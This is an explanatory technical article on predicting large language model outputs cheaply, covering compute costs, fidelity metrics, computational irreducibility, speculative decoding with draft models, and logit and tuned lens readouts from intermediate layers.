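# Cheap ways to predict what a large language model will output

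## What it means to predict a model without running it in full

A large language model writes text by repeatedly computing which small piece of text is likely to come next. This takes a lot of computation, and a good guess at the result is often enough. A company that serves the model to customers wants faster answers, and someone who monitors its safety wants a warning before it produces a harmful answer. Researchers have found several ways to make such guesses with much less computation. How good the guesses are depends heavily on what someone wants to predict and how they measure accuracy. The *target model* is the model whose output someone wants to predict.

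### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has a list of 32,000 tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a row of 5,120 numbers, and sends the vector through 40 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector on its own. The vectors that the layers produce, one per token per layer, are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token on the list. One run of the network over a text is called a *forward pass*.

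A forward pass produces probabilities, and separate software uses them to pick a token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, while *sampling* draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked about one time in five. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the network again to pick the next one, as *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, describes. This loop normally ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

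A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The software saves the part that later tokens will need, and each new pass processes only the newest token instead of the whole text. Generating an answer still takes one pass per token, in order, because the model can't start on token 500 before token 499 exists. But the prompt's tokens all exist from the start, so the network can process them together. The resulting *prompt activations* are available before the first word of the answer.

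### What a run costs, and what one can save

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds a term that grows with the length of the text. In the paper's formula, this term reaches 2N only when the number of tokens is about twelve times the number of entries in each of the model's vectors, which is about 61,000 tokens for Llama 2 13B. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that only this fraction adds to the arithmetic.

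The compute for a run is therefore roughly 2N times the number of tokens in the prompt and answer combined. There are three ways to reduce it. The first is to use a smaller N, with a draft model that guesses the next tokens or a distilled student that stands in for its teacher. The second is to use fewer layers, by reading the output from an intermediate layer. The third is to generate fewer tokens, or none, by using prompt activations to forecast the answer or whether it will be successful.

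If a prompt has 200 tokens and the answer has 2,000, the full run processes about 2,200 tokens. Reading the prompt takes 1/11 of the work, and a predictor that also stops halfway through the layers needs only 1/22. This simple rule counts only tokens and layers, but including attention and the final output step hardly changes the result at this length. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on models that interpret electrocardiograms, contains formulas that include both. With the dimensions of Llama 2 13B, they give the prompt's share as 8.7%, compared with 9.1% under the simple rule.

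A predictor that stops after the prompt can save a larger share of the time than of the operations. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a desktop workstation read 13,029 tokens and wrote 19,219 to check a manuscript against a reporting guideline. Reading was 40% of the arithmetic by the 2N rule, but it took only 16.9 of nearly 600 seconds, or 3% of the time. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, this is because a chip reading a prompt loads each parameter from memory once and uses it for many tokens. When the chip writes, it loads the same parameters for a single token, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that one of Google's chips has to process about 240 tokens together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

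How much a predictor saves depends on the task. When the same Qwen model helped with peer review, it read 78,983 tokens and wrote only 3,505. Reading took about 96% of the arithmetic. A predictor that has to run the whole prompt through every layer would therefore have saved almost none of the arithmetic, although writing still took 59% of the time.

The compute used per prediction doesn't include the compute used to collect training data. Most predictors learn from recorded runs of the target. Somebody runs the model in full on thousands of prompts, records the outputs, and fits the predictor to them. Suppose there are 10,000 recorded runs. If a prediction uses 1/22 of the compute of a full run, each one saves 21/22 of a run, so the predictor has to make about 10,500 further predictions to save as much compute as its training data took. That is a small number for a busy public service, which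 may have the logs anyway. A researcher who wants to examine 500 prompts would use less compute by running the model. A new version of the target may require a new set of recorded runs.

### What there is to predict

"The output" can mean several things, and a predictor may do well on one and badly on another. The smallest is the next token, for which we measure how often the predictor's single guess matches the model's token.

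Predicting the whole distribution, meaning the probability of every possible next token, is harder. The standard measure of error is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. If the target gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the predictor gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, which is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

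A predictor can also aim for the exact text of an answer, but small error rates compound over many tokens. A predictor that is right 99% of the time at each token gets a 100-token passage entirely right only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent.

The last kind of prediction is about coarse properties of the output, such as whether the model refuses, which option of a multiple-choice question it picks, or whether the program it writes will run. Thousands of different texts count as a refusal, and you can predict a refusal without predicting which of them the model will write. For many practical purposes the coarse property is what matters, and it can be far easier to predict than the exact text.

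Chance limits all of these except the distribution. Take the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again and let the software sample. The best possible guess is the most probable token, every time, and it matches 70% of the time. No amount of insight into the network improves on that, since the remaining uncertainty comes from a random draw that has not happened yet. Now let a perfect copy of the target make the guess by sampling a token of its own. The two agree when both draw the first token, or both the second, or both the third:

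0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

An independent run of the same model, then, predicts the model's next token only 54% of the time, even though its total variation distance from the target is 0. A predictor that always names the top token has a distance of 0.3 but matches more often, 70% of the time. Which predictor is better depends on whether one wants the most likely token or accurate probabilities.

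A reported match rate of 54% can come from a mediocre predictor or a perfect one, and we can't tell which without knowing how often two runs of the target model on the same prompt match. The same kind of limit applies to coarse properties, such as whether the model refuses. If it refuses a prompt in 80% of sampled runs, nobody can predict whether a single run will be a refusal with more than 80% accuracy. Greedy decoding removes the random sampling, which raises the limit to 100%.

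### Keeping score

*Fidelity* is how often, or how closely, a predictor matches the target, whether or not the target is right. *Accuracy* on a task is how often an answer is correct. People easily confuse the two because a good imitation of a good model will usually score well too, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Suppose a target and a predictor each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. They agree on every question if they get the same ones wrong, but on only 60% if they never get the same question wrong.

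A student model trained to imitate a teacher can match it more closely without becoming more accurate. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), which distinguishes fidelity to the teacher from accuracy, reports experiments in which image classifiers matched their teachers more closely as the set of artificial training images grew. The students' accuracy on test images fell in one experiment and rose slightly in another. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's own performance. Someone who wants to know what a model will do, including its mistakes, has to measure fidelity directly.

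Even a directly measured fidelity means little without a *baseline*, the score a predictor can reach without any insight into the target. If the target refuses 5% of prompts, the rule "it never refuses" is right 95% of the time but misses every refusal. Suppose another predictor catches 80% of refusals and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, it flags 40 of the 50 refusals and 95 of the 950 prompts that the model answers. It is right on 895 prompts, or 89.5%, which is a lower score than the rule's, but it is more useful.

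For this reason researchers often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a predictor that gives each case a score, this is the probability that a random positive case, here a refused prompt, scores higher than a random negative one. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1. The rule "it never refuses" gives every prompt the same score, and since ties count half, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC does not account for how rare the positive cases are. The predictor with 40 hits and 95 false alarms may have a respectable AUROC even though seven in ten of its warnings are wrong.

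Many of the predictors that produce such scores are *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score. On Llama 2 13B this takes about 10,000 operations, while sending one token through the network takes some 26 billion, so almost all the computation goes into producing the activations. The fair baseline for a probe is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, because if a word filter predicts refusals just as well, the activations are unnecessary.

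Some predictors may also abstain. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which such a predictor makes a prediction. If a predictor has 98% fidelity at 40% coverage, somebody still has to run the target on the other 60% of prompts or do without an answer. The covered cases also tend to be easy, and a crude baseline may score almost as high on them, so one should compute the baseline on the same cases.

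### Computational irreducibility

All of this assumes that a shortcut exists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued that many processes have none. In *A New Kind of Science*, he calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes almost as many steps as the process itself. His examples are cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed local rule determines each new row from the one before. He shows that some settle into repetition, so a simple formula gives their state after any number of steps. For others, it seems that the only way to learn row one million is to compute all the rows before it.

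How common computationally irreducible processes are is a matter of conjecture, and they are hard to define. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, note that it would be too strict to require every predictor to pass through exactly the same states as the system, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct the last one without taking a real shortcut. They also point out that the notion makes sense only for infinite families of cases, since the fastest program for any single finite result is the one that prints it. Similarly, a stored language model answer predicts the output for one prompt perfectly with almost no computation, so the interesting predictors are those that work on prompts nobody has run before.

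There is some reason to think language models are irreducible in the worst case. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) proved that a model which keeps extending its own text can carry out any algorithm if the text can grow without limit. They found a prompt under which a Llama 4 model, with greedy decoding, correctly executes all 1,857 rules of a simple universal computer. Zwirn and Delahaye give a theorem that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a modest factor that grows with the square of a logarithm. Together these results suggest that no method using much less compute than the model itself can predict the exact output for every prompt, since someone could put a hard computation into the prompt.

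That obstacle is narrower than it may seem, because ordinary requests are not worst cases, and because results of this kind concern how the number of steps grows, while much of the possible saving on a language model comes from reducing the computation in each step. In the example of the 1,857 rules, the Llama model performs billions of operations for every token it writes under that prompt. A small lookup table of the rules would give the same symbols with very little computation, though it would still have to go through every step in order. A smaller model or fewer layers can therefore save real computation even on an irreducible process. Forecasting the final answer from the prompt alone means skipping the steps, and irreducibility would be an obstacle to that.

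Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, raised a different objection, that people rarely want every detail. They took the 256 simplest cellular automata, merged neighbouring cells into blocks, and searched for a second automaton that reproduces the behaviour of the blocks exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256. For example, the automaton called rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns, but if you group its cells in threes and mark a block only when all three cells are on, the blocks follow rule 128, which is simple and easily predicted. They even found a predictable coarse description of rule 110, a universal computer and the only one of the 256 known to be irreducible. That description is trivial, though, because it tracks a five-cell pattern that can occur only in the starting row. Its prediction that the pattern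 will be gone after the first step is correct but tells us little, like the prediction that a model never refuses.

The same disagreement has come up over AI systems. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on AI safety, argues that advanced systems will plausibly be irreducible, meaning that the most efficient way to predict one is to run it, and that coarse models can make robust predictions of only limited scope. A commenter replied that nobody can foresee the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can foresee that it will win. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean W. Ball expects engineers to make neural networks fairly or perhaps very predictable, though possibly never perfectly so. Wolfram himself accepts that irreducible systems contain what he calls pockets of reducibility,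 and in *Can AI Solve Science?* he tested whether a neural network could find them. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. It continued the simple stretches correctly but the complicated ones only roughly, and its errors grew after the first small mistake.

Measurements on real language models bear on this dispute but cannot settle it. If a predictor matches a target on 90% of new prompts with a twentieth of the computation, then most of the target's computation was unnecessary for knowing the result, at least for similar prompts and that particular question. The finding doesn't extend to other prompts or finer questions. A predictor's failure proves even less, because someone may later find a better predictor. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not say whether they failed on 16 automata for some deep reason or because they ran out of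 computer time. Measured fidelity is therefore a lower bound on how predictable a model is. The only upper bound that is simple to calculate is the one set by randomness in the model's output.

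## Draft models that guess the next tokens

A small model can often guess the next few tokens that a large one would write. In speculative decoding, a small *draft model* writes a few tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues described the same procedure that year in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*.

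Speculative decoding is meant to speed up text generation. Loading the parameters is the slow part of generation, so the large model can check five tokens in one pass in little more time than it takes to write one. Each round also compares the small model with the large one token by token, so speculative decoding produces a lot of data on how well the small model predicts the large one.

### One round, step by step

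Suppose the draft model proposes k = 4 tokens per round. It generates them one at a time, with one pass of its small network per token, and the software records the probabilities it gave at each step. The target model then runs once over the text with the four proposed tokens attached, processing them together as it does the tokens of a prompt. This pass gives the target's probabilities at five positions, one for each proposed token and one for the token after them.

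The software then goes through the proposed tokens from left to right. It accepts a token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the probability that the target model gives the token and q(x) is the probability that the draft model gave it. If p(x) is at least as high as q(x), the software always accepts the token. If p(x) is half of q(x), it accepts the token half the time.

At the first rejection, the software throws away the rest of the draft, because the draft model wrote those tokens as a continuation of the rejected one. It then draws a replacement for the rejected token from a leftover distribution, which it computes by subtracting q from p for every token on the list, setting negative results to zero, and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. If the software accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth from the target's probabilities at the last position, which the pass has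 already computed. A round therefore adds at least one token and at most k + 1.

### Why the output stays the same

The procedure produces each token with exactly the probability that the target model alone would have given it. This follows from adding the probabilities of the two ways a token x can end up at a given position.

The draft model may propose x and the check may accept it. This happens with probability q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)).

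The software can also output x by rejecting the proposed token, whatever it was, and then drawing x from the leftover distribution. A rejection has probability 1 − Σ min(p, q), summed over all tokens. The leftover distribution gives x the probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) divided by the sum of these differences over all tokens, which is also 1 − Σ min(p, q). Multiplying the two probabilities cancels this sum, so the probability of outputting x this way is max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

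Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x). The sum doesn't depend on q, so a bad draft model makes the procedure slow but can't change the distribution of the text.

For example, the target model might give tokens A, B and C probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the draft model gives them q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The draft model proposes A 50% of the time and C 10% of the time, and both always pass. It proposes B 40% of the time, and B passes with probability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The check therefore rejects B in 20% of all cases, and A always replaces it because the leftover distribution contains only A. As a result, A appears with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, B with 0.2 and C with 0.1, which matches the target distribution.

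### The acceptance rate

The *acceptance rate* is the probability that the check accepts a proposed token, given that it accepted all earlier ones in the draft. At a single position it is the sum of the first route over all tokens:

a = Σ min(p, q) = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8

The sum Σ min(p, q) is 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q. For each token, |p − q| equals p + q − 2·min(p, q). The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, which is 1 − Σ min(p, q) because p and q each sum to 1. In the example, the distance is 0.2.

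The acceptance rate of 0.8 is higher than the probability that tokens drawn independently from the two distributions would match, which is 0.35 + 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.44. The check does better because it makes the target's token depend on the draft's, keeping the proposed token as often as it can without distorting the target's probabilities. No rule that preserves those probabilities could keep it more often, because the draft model proposes x with probability q(x) and the target must write x with probability p(x), so the two can agree on x with probability at most min(p(x), q(x)). The acceptance rate therefore measures how closely the draft model's distribution matches the target's. A perfect copy of the target has an acceptance rate of 1, even though it matched an independent run only 54% of the time in the earlier example.

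Under greedy decoding, the acceptance rate is the share of proposals for which the two models have the same top token, because each model always picks its top token. In the example, both models rank A first, so greedy decoding would accept every time even though their distributions differ.

To get the number of tokens per round, suppose that each proposed token has the same chance a of passing. The first j tokens all pass with probability a^j, and the target adds one token of its own, so the expected number is

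1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the formula gives 3.36. It assumes that acceptances are independent, which is only roughly true because real text has easy and hard stretches. In *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B drafted seven tokens at a time for Qwen3-8B, which is about thirteen times as large. With greedy decoding, an average of 3.05 of the seven tokens were accepted. At least a quarter of the drafts were accepted whole, more than the 19% expected from a constant acceptance rate of 0.79, which would give the same average.

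### Kinds of draft model

The first draft models were small language models. Leviathan and colleagues used a 77-million-parameter drafter for T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to translate English into German. The drafter was less than 1% of the target's size, and its acceptance rate was 0.75 with greedy decoding and 0.62 with sampling. A drafter ten times larger reached only 0.82 and 0.71. They also tried a bigram table, which looks up the next token from the previous one alone and takes almost no computation, and it still reached about 0.2. For LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, a 100-million-parameter drafter reached 0.61 with greedy decoding and 0.57 with sampling. Chen and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a 4-billion-parameter drafter and generated text 2 to 2.5 times faster.

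Later drafters use the target's activations as well as the text. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them and puts the typical size of a drafter at 1% to 5% of the target's parameters. Medusa attaches several small prediction heads to the target's last layer. One head guesses the token after next, another the token after that, and so on, all at the same time. Because no head's guess depends on the others, the guesses may not fit together. For example, if the text could continue with "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", the heads may propose "San Angeles". EAGLE-3 avoids this by generating its draft one token at a time. It is a single transformer layer that takes in the tokens so far and a mixture of activations from several depths of the target.

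Some developers build the drafter into the model. DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters in its released form, comes with a multi-token prediction module that its developers trained with the rest of the network. Anyone who runs the model can use this module as a drafter.

Even a small network takes time to write a draft one token at a time, so parallel drafters predict several tokens at once. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD developed PARD-2, a small language model that receives a row of placeholders after the text and fills them all in one pass. DFlash does the same with a small diffusion model, a network trained to restore masked tokens in a block.

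In self-speculation, the target model drafts tokens using only part of its network, for example by stopping after an early layer or skipping some layers, and then checks them with a full pass. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) names Kangaroo and Draft & Verify as two systems that reuse parts of the target this way. Here the acceptance rate measures how often the skipped layers make no difference to the token or, with sampling, how little they shift the probabilities.

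### Measured rates

Recent studies usually report the average number of tokens per round, which depends on draft length as well as the quality of the guesses. The table therefore converts each published average into the constant acceptance rate that would produce it under the formula above. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for greedy decoding and the second is for sampling at temperature 1, which draws from the model's unmodified probabilities. The chat prompts come from MT-Bench, the programming tasks from HumanEval, and the school math problems from GSM8K. The draft length was 6 for Medusa, 16 for DFlash and PARD-2, and 7 for all others.

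| Target | Drafter | Chat | Code | Maths | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B, separate model | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.85 / 0.84 | Xia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B, separate model | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.88 | Xia and colleagues |
| Gemma4-31B | Gemma4-E2B, separate model | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.96 | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EAGLE-3, reads activations | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.83 / 0.78 | Samarin and colleagues |
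| Qwen3-235B | EAGLE-3, reads activations | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.81 | Samarin and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | EAGLE-3, reads activations | 0.66 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.62 | Samarin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medusa heads | 0.52 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.45 | Samarin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | built-in module, as released | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.72 | Samarin and colleagues |
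| DeepSeek-V3 | built-in module, trained further | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.87 | Samarin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | DFlash, parallel, reads activations | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.82 | An and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | PARD-2, parallel, reads activations | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 | An and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | PARD-2, parallel, text only | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 | An and colleagues |

Most of the rates lie between 0.6 and 0.9. The Gemma pair's rate is higher, but it comes from a preprint whose results tables still have some empty cells.

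For most pairs of draft and target models, chat is harder to predict than code or mathematics. PARD-2 with activations added 8.3 tokens per round on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 3.9 on chat. This is probably because programs and calculations contain many tokens that are largely determined by the preceding text, such as a closing bracket or a number copied from the line above. One exception is gpt-oss-120b, for which code is the hardest of the three tasks.

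The size of the target doesn't explain the differences well. Qwen3-235B is nearly twice as large as gpt-oss-120b, yet the same kind of drafter predicts it much better. How the drafter was trained matters a great deal. On chat with greedy decoding, three EAGLE-3 drafters for Llama-3.1-8B published by other developers gave 3.08, 3.44 and 3.54 tokens per round, while one that Samarin and colleagues trained from scratch gave 3.75. Comparisons between designs are therefore unreliable when inventors train their own drafter but download the weights for its competitor. An and colleagues report only 2.05 tokens per round on chat for EAGLE-3 on Qwen3-8B, using weights from a third party.

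### Temperature and position

In nearly all of these pairs, the acceptance rate is somewhat lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, but it can also be higher, because different errors cause rejections in the two modes. In the example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), greedy decoding accepts every time and sampling only 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the target gives two tokens nearly equal probability, with p = (0.46, 0.44, 0.10), and the draft model has q = (0.449, 0.451, 0.10). Sampling then accepts 98.9% of the time because the distributions are almost identical, but greedy decoding rejects the draft every time because the two models rank different tokens first. Which mode has the higher acceptance rate overall depends on how often each situation occurs.

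The effect of temperature on how many drafted tokens are accepted also depends on how the draft model was trained. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the standard Qwen3-0.6B drafter dropped from 3.05 accepted tokens with greedy decoding to 2.82 at temperature 1. When they trained the same drafter to increase the overlap between its distribution and the large model's at the temperature in use, the same change in temperature raised the number from 3.06 to 3.17.

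Software can also lower the measured acceptance rate. Samarin and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, always had the drafter propose its top token, even when the target was sampling. The check then accepts that token only with the probability the target gives it, which is 0.7 instead of 0.8 in the first example. They corrected this for their measurements, and vLLM later added a proper sampling option.

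Later tokens in a draft are less likely to be used, for two reasons. A token is kept only if it and all earlier ones are accepted, so at a constant acceptance rate of 0.8 the fourth token is kept in only 41% of rounds. The acceptance rate also often falls with position, as An and colleagues found on programming tasks, because the draft model is predicting further ahead with less information. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developers trained its released built-in module to guess one token beyond the next, so to draft further it has to use its own guesses as input. Samarin and colleagues trained the module for one more pass over their data on drafting several tokens in a row. Tokens per round on mathematics rose from 3.41 to 5.67, so much of the target model's apparent unpredictability had come from the module's lack of training on this task.

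Parallel drafters can do worse when they draft longer blocks than they were trained on. Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding*, report that DFlash, working in blocks of 16, got its whole draft accepted in 10.9% of rounds, which suggests that longer drafts could help. But when they ran a drafter trained on blocks of 16 with blocks of 32, the average fell from 6.01 to 5.71 tokens per round. The extra positions made the early guesses worse because every position in a diffusion drafter's block influences every other, which is not the case in a drafter that writes from left to right. Training on a mixture of block lengths raised the average with blocks of 32 to 6.38.

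### How close the models must be under greedy decoding

Developers usually train a drafter to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the target model's next-token distribution, q is the drafter's, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that the target favours. Sharma asked how small it must be to guarantee that greedy decoding accepts the draft.

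The answer comes from finding the cheapest way to fool the check. Let p₀ be the probability of the target's top token and p₁ that of its runner-up. A draft model causes a rejection as soon as it ranks some other token at least level with the top one. The smallest change that achieves this leaves all other tokens alone and gives each of the first two the average of p₀ and p₁. The divergence of that change is

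M = p₀ · log(2p₀/(p₀ + p₁)) + p₁ · log(2p₁/(p₀ + p₁))

If a draft model's divergence from the target model is below a threshold M, the two models have the same top token, so greedy decoding accepts the draft's proposal. For example, M is 0.147 when the target's distribution is p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A draft model with q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.097, which is below M, so greedy decoding accepts its proposal.

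The threshold never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, which it approaches as the probability of the target's top token nears 1. It shrinks towards zero as the probabilities of the top two tokens get closer. For p = (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) it is 0.0002, and few real draft models come that close to the target. Sharma also gives a simpler rule. If the divergence is at most ε, the draft is guaranteed to have the same top token as the target whenever the target's lead, p₀ − p₁, is greater than √(2ε). For a divergence of 0.02, the lead must be greater than 0.2.

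Sharma ran two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on 500 chat prompts and recorded their probabilities at each of 128 steps. Both models usually gave their top token a very high probability. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the median was 0.99, and the median threshold was 0.62. But at one step in twenty the threshold was 0.007 or less. A draft model with a low average divergence could still fail at these near-ties, because under greedy decoding its guess is correct only if it picks the same top token.

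These thresholds are guarantees for the worst possible draft model and do not predict how often an actual one fails. Sharma tested no draft models. A draft model with q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is far more confident than a target with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its divergence of 0.59 is four times the threshold, yet greedy decoding accepts its proposal because both models rank the same token first.

With sampling, too, the drafter with the lowest divergence may not have the highest acceptance, because acceptance depends on how much its distribution overlaps with the large model's. Samarin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. The curve with the lowest KL divergence is wide and overlaps with the original by 50.2%, while the best possible curve overlaps by 60.2%. The same trade-off applies to a small drafter, which can't match the large model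 exactly. When they trained EAGLE-3 for Qwen3-235B partly on overlap instead of on divergence alone, the average rose from 3.77 to 4.08 tokens per round with sampling, but only from 4.25 to 4.32 with greedy decoding.

One common way around near-ties is to let the drafter propose a tree of alternatives, with several candidates at each step, and to continue along whichever branch contains the target's token. This makes prediction easier because the drafter only needs to include the right token among its guesses. With two candidates per step, the lowest twentieth of Sharma's thresholds for the 4-billion-parameter model begins at 0.099 instead of 0.007. Xia and colleagues found that a tree raised the average number of accepted tokens for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B from 3.05 to 4.49 under greedy decoding.

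The other way is to relax the check. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, for instance, can accept a token if its target probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The text may differ from what the target would have produced. The acceptance rate under such a rule counts some mismatches as matches, so it doesn't measure fidelity and isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

### What an accepted token tells us about the target

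A small model with an acceptance rate of 0.8 would reproduce less than four fifths of the target's text if it wrote alone, because the target would no longer correct its mistakes. When the target rejects a drafted token, it supplies its own, and the next draft starts from exactly what the target would have written. The target therefore most often supplies the tokens that are hardest for the drafter. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, it contributes one token out of every 3.36, or 30% of the text. Without these corrections, the drafter's errors would compound with length, and it would soon be continuing a different text.

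Many of the accepted tokens are also easy to predict. Leviathan and colleagues tested a bigram table, which uses only the previous token, and a fifth of its proposals were accepted. An and colleagues found that acceptance rises strongly with the target's confidence. A high acceptance rate may mean that the drafter has captured something specific about the target, or that most competent models would have written the same tokens.

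PARD-2 offers some evidence on this, because the same drafter can work with or without the target's activations. On Qwen3-8B, it averages 6.98 tokens per round over four tasks with the activations and 6.14 with only the text, so most of its success doesn't depend on them. The gap may even overstate the activations' value, since about 90% of the drafter's training examples included them. With only the text, the drafter also averages 6.03 tokens per round for Qwen3-14B and 5.75 for Qwen3-32B, so it must be relying largely on what the three targets have in common.

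When a drafter reads the target model's activations, its acceptance rate reflects both models' computation, because the target has already run the preceding text through all its layers and the drafter starts from the result. The rate therefore indicates how much information the activations contain about later tokens, but such a drafter cannot replace running the target.

Speculative decoding saves time, but none of the target's arithmetic. The target still processes every token that ends up in the text, as well as the rejected ones. At a = 0.8 and k = 4, it processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it keeps, about 49% more than in ordinary decoding, and the drafter's work is extra. The time saved varies with the hardware and the model. Samarin and colleagues measured 4.82 tokens per round on code for Llama-3.1-8B, which made it 3.3 times as fast, while about 3.1 tokens per round made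 gpt-oss-20b only 1.3 times as fast. These figures are for one user at a time. The speedup shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because its arithmetic units then have less idle time. Dropping the check would save the target's arithmetic, but the drafter's wrong guesses would go undetected.

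## Reading the output from intermediate layers

A draft model is a separate network, but the target model's own middle layers can also supply a guess at the next token. If the guess after layer 20 of 40 matches the full network's choice, the last 20 layers did not change it, and stopping there would have saved half the computation. Some researchers use these guesses to study how models work, and others use them to make models faster.

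### The logit lens

A transformer layer adds a correction to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. After the last layer, the network normalises the vector, which brings its entries to a standard scale, and multiplies it by an output matrix W with one row per token on the list. This gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. If h is the vector after some middle layer, the final logits are

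W · Norm(h + the sum of all later corrections)

The *logit lens* leaves out the later corrections:

LogitLens(h) = W · Norm(h)

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It needs no training, and on GPT-2 its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens is much less reliable on other models. On a sample passage, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the last token the model had read.

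The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the full model. If the lens were unbiased, these averages would agree, even if it were wrong about individual tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two sets of averages was 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token about one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it. For comparison, the divergence between the averages for Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two complete models of very different size, is only 0.0068 bits.

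### The tuned lens

Part of the bias has a simple cause. Suppose the later layers add roughly the same vector to every activation, whatever the text. The logit lens leaves this vector out, so all its predictions are off in the same direction. Layers also encode information differently, and the differences grow with the distance between them. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues corrects both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer ℓ:

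TunedLens_ℓ(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

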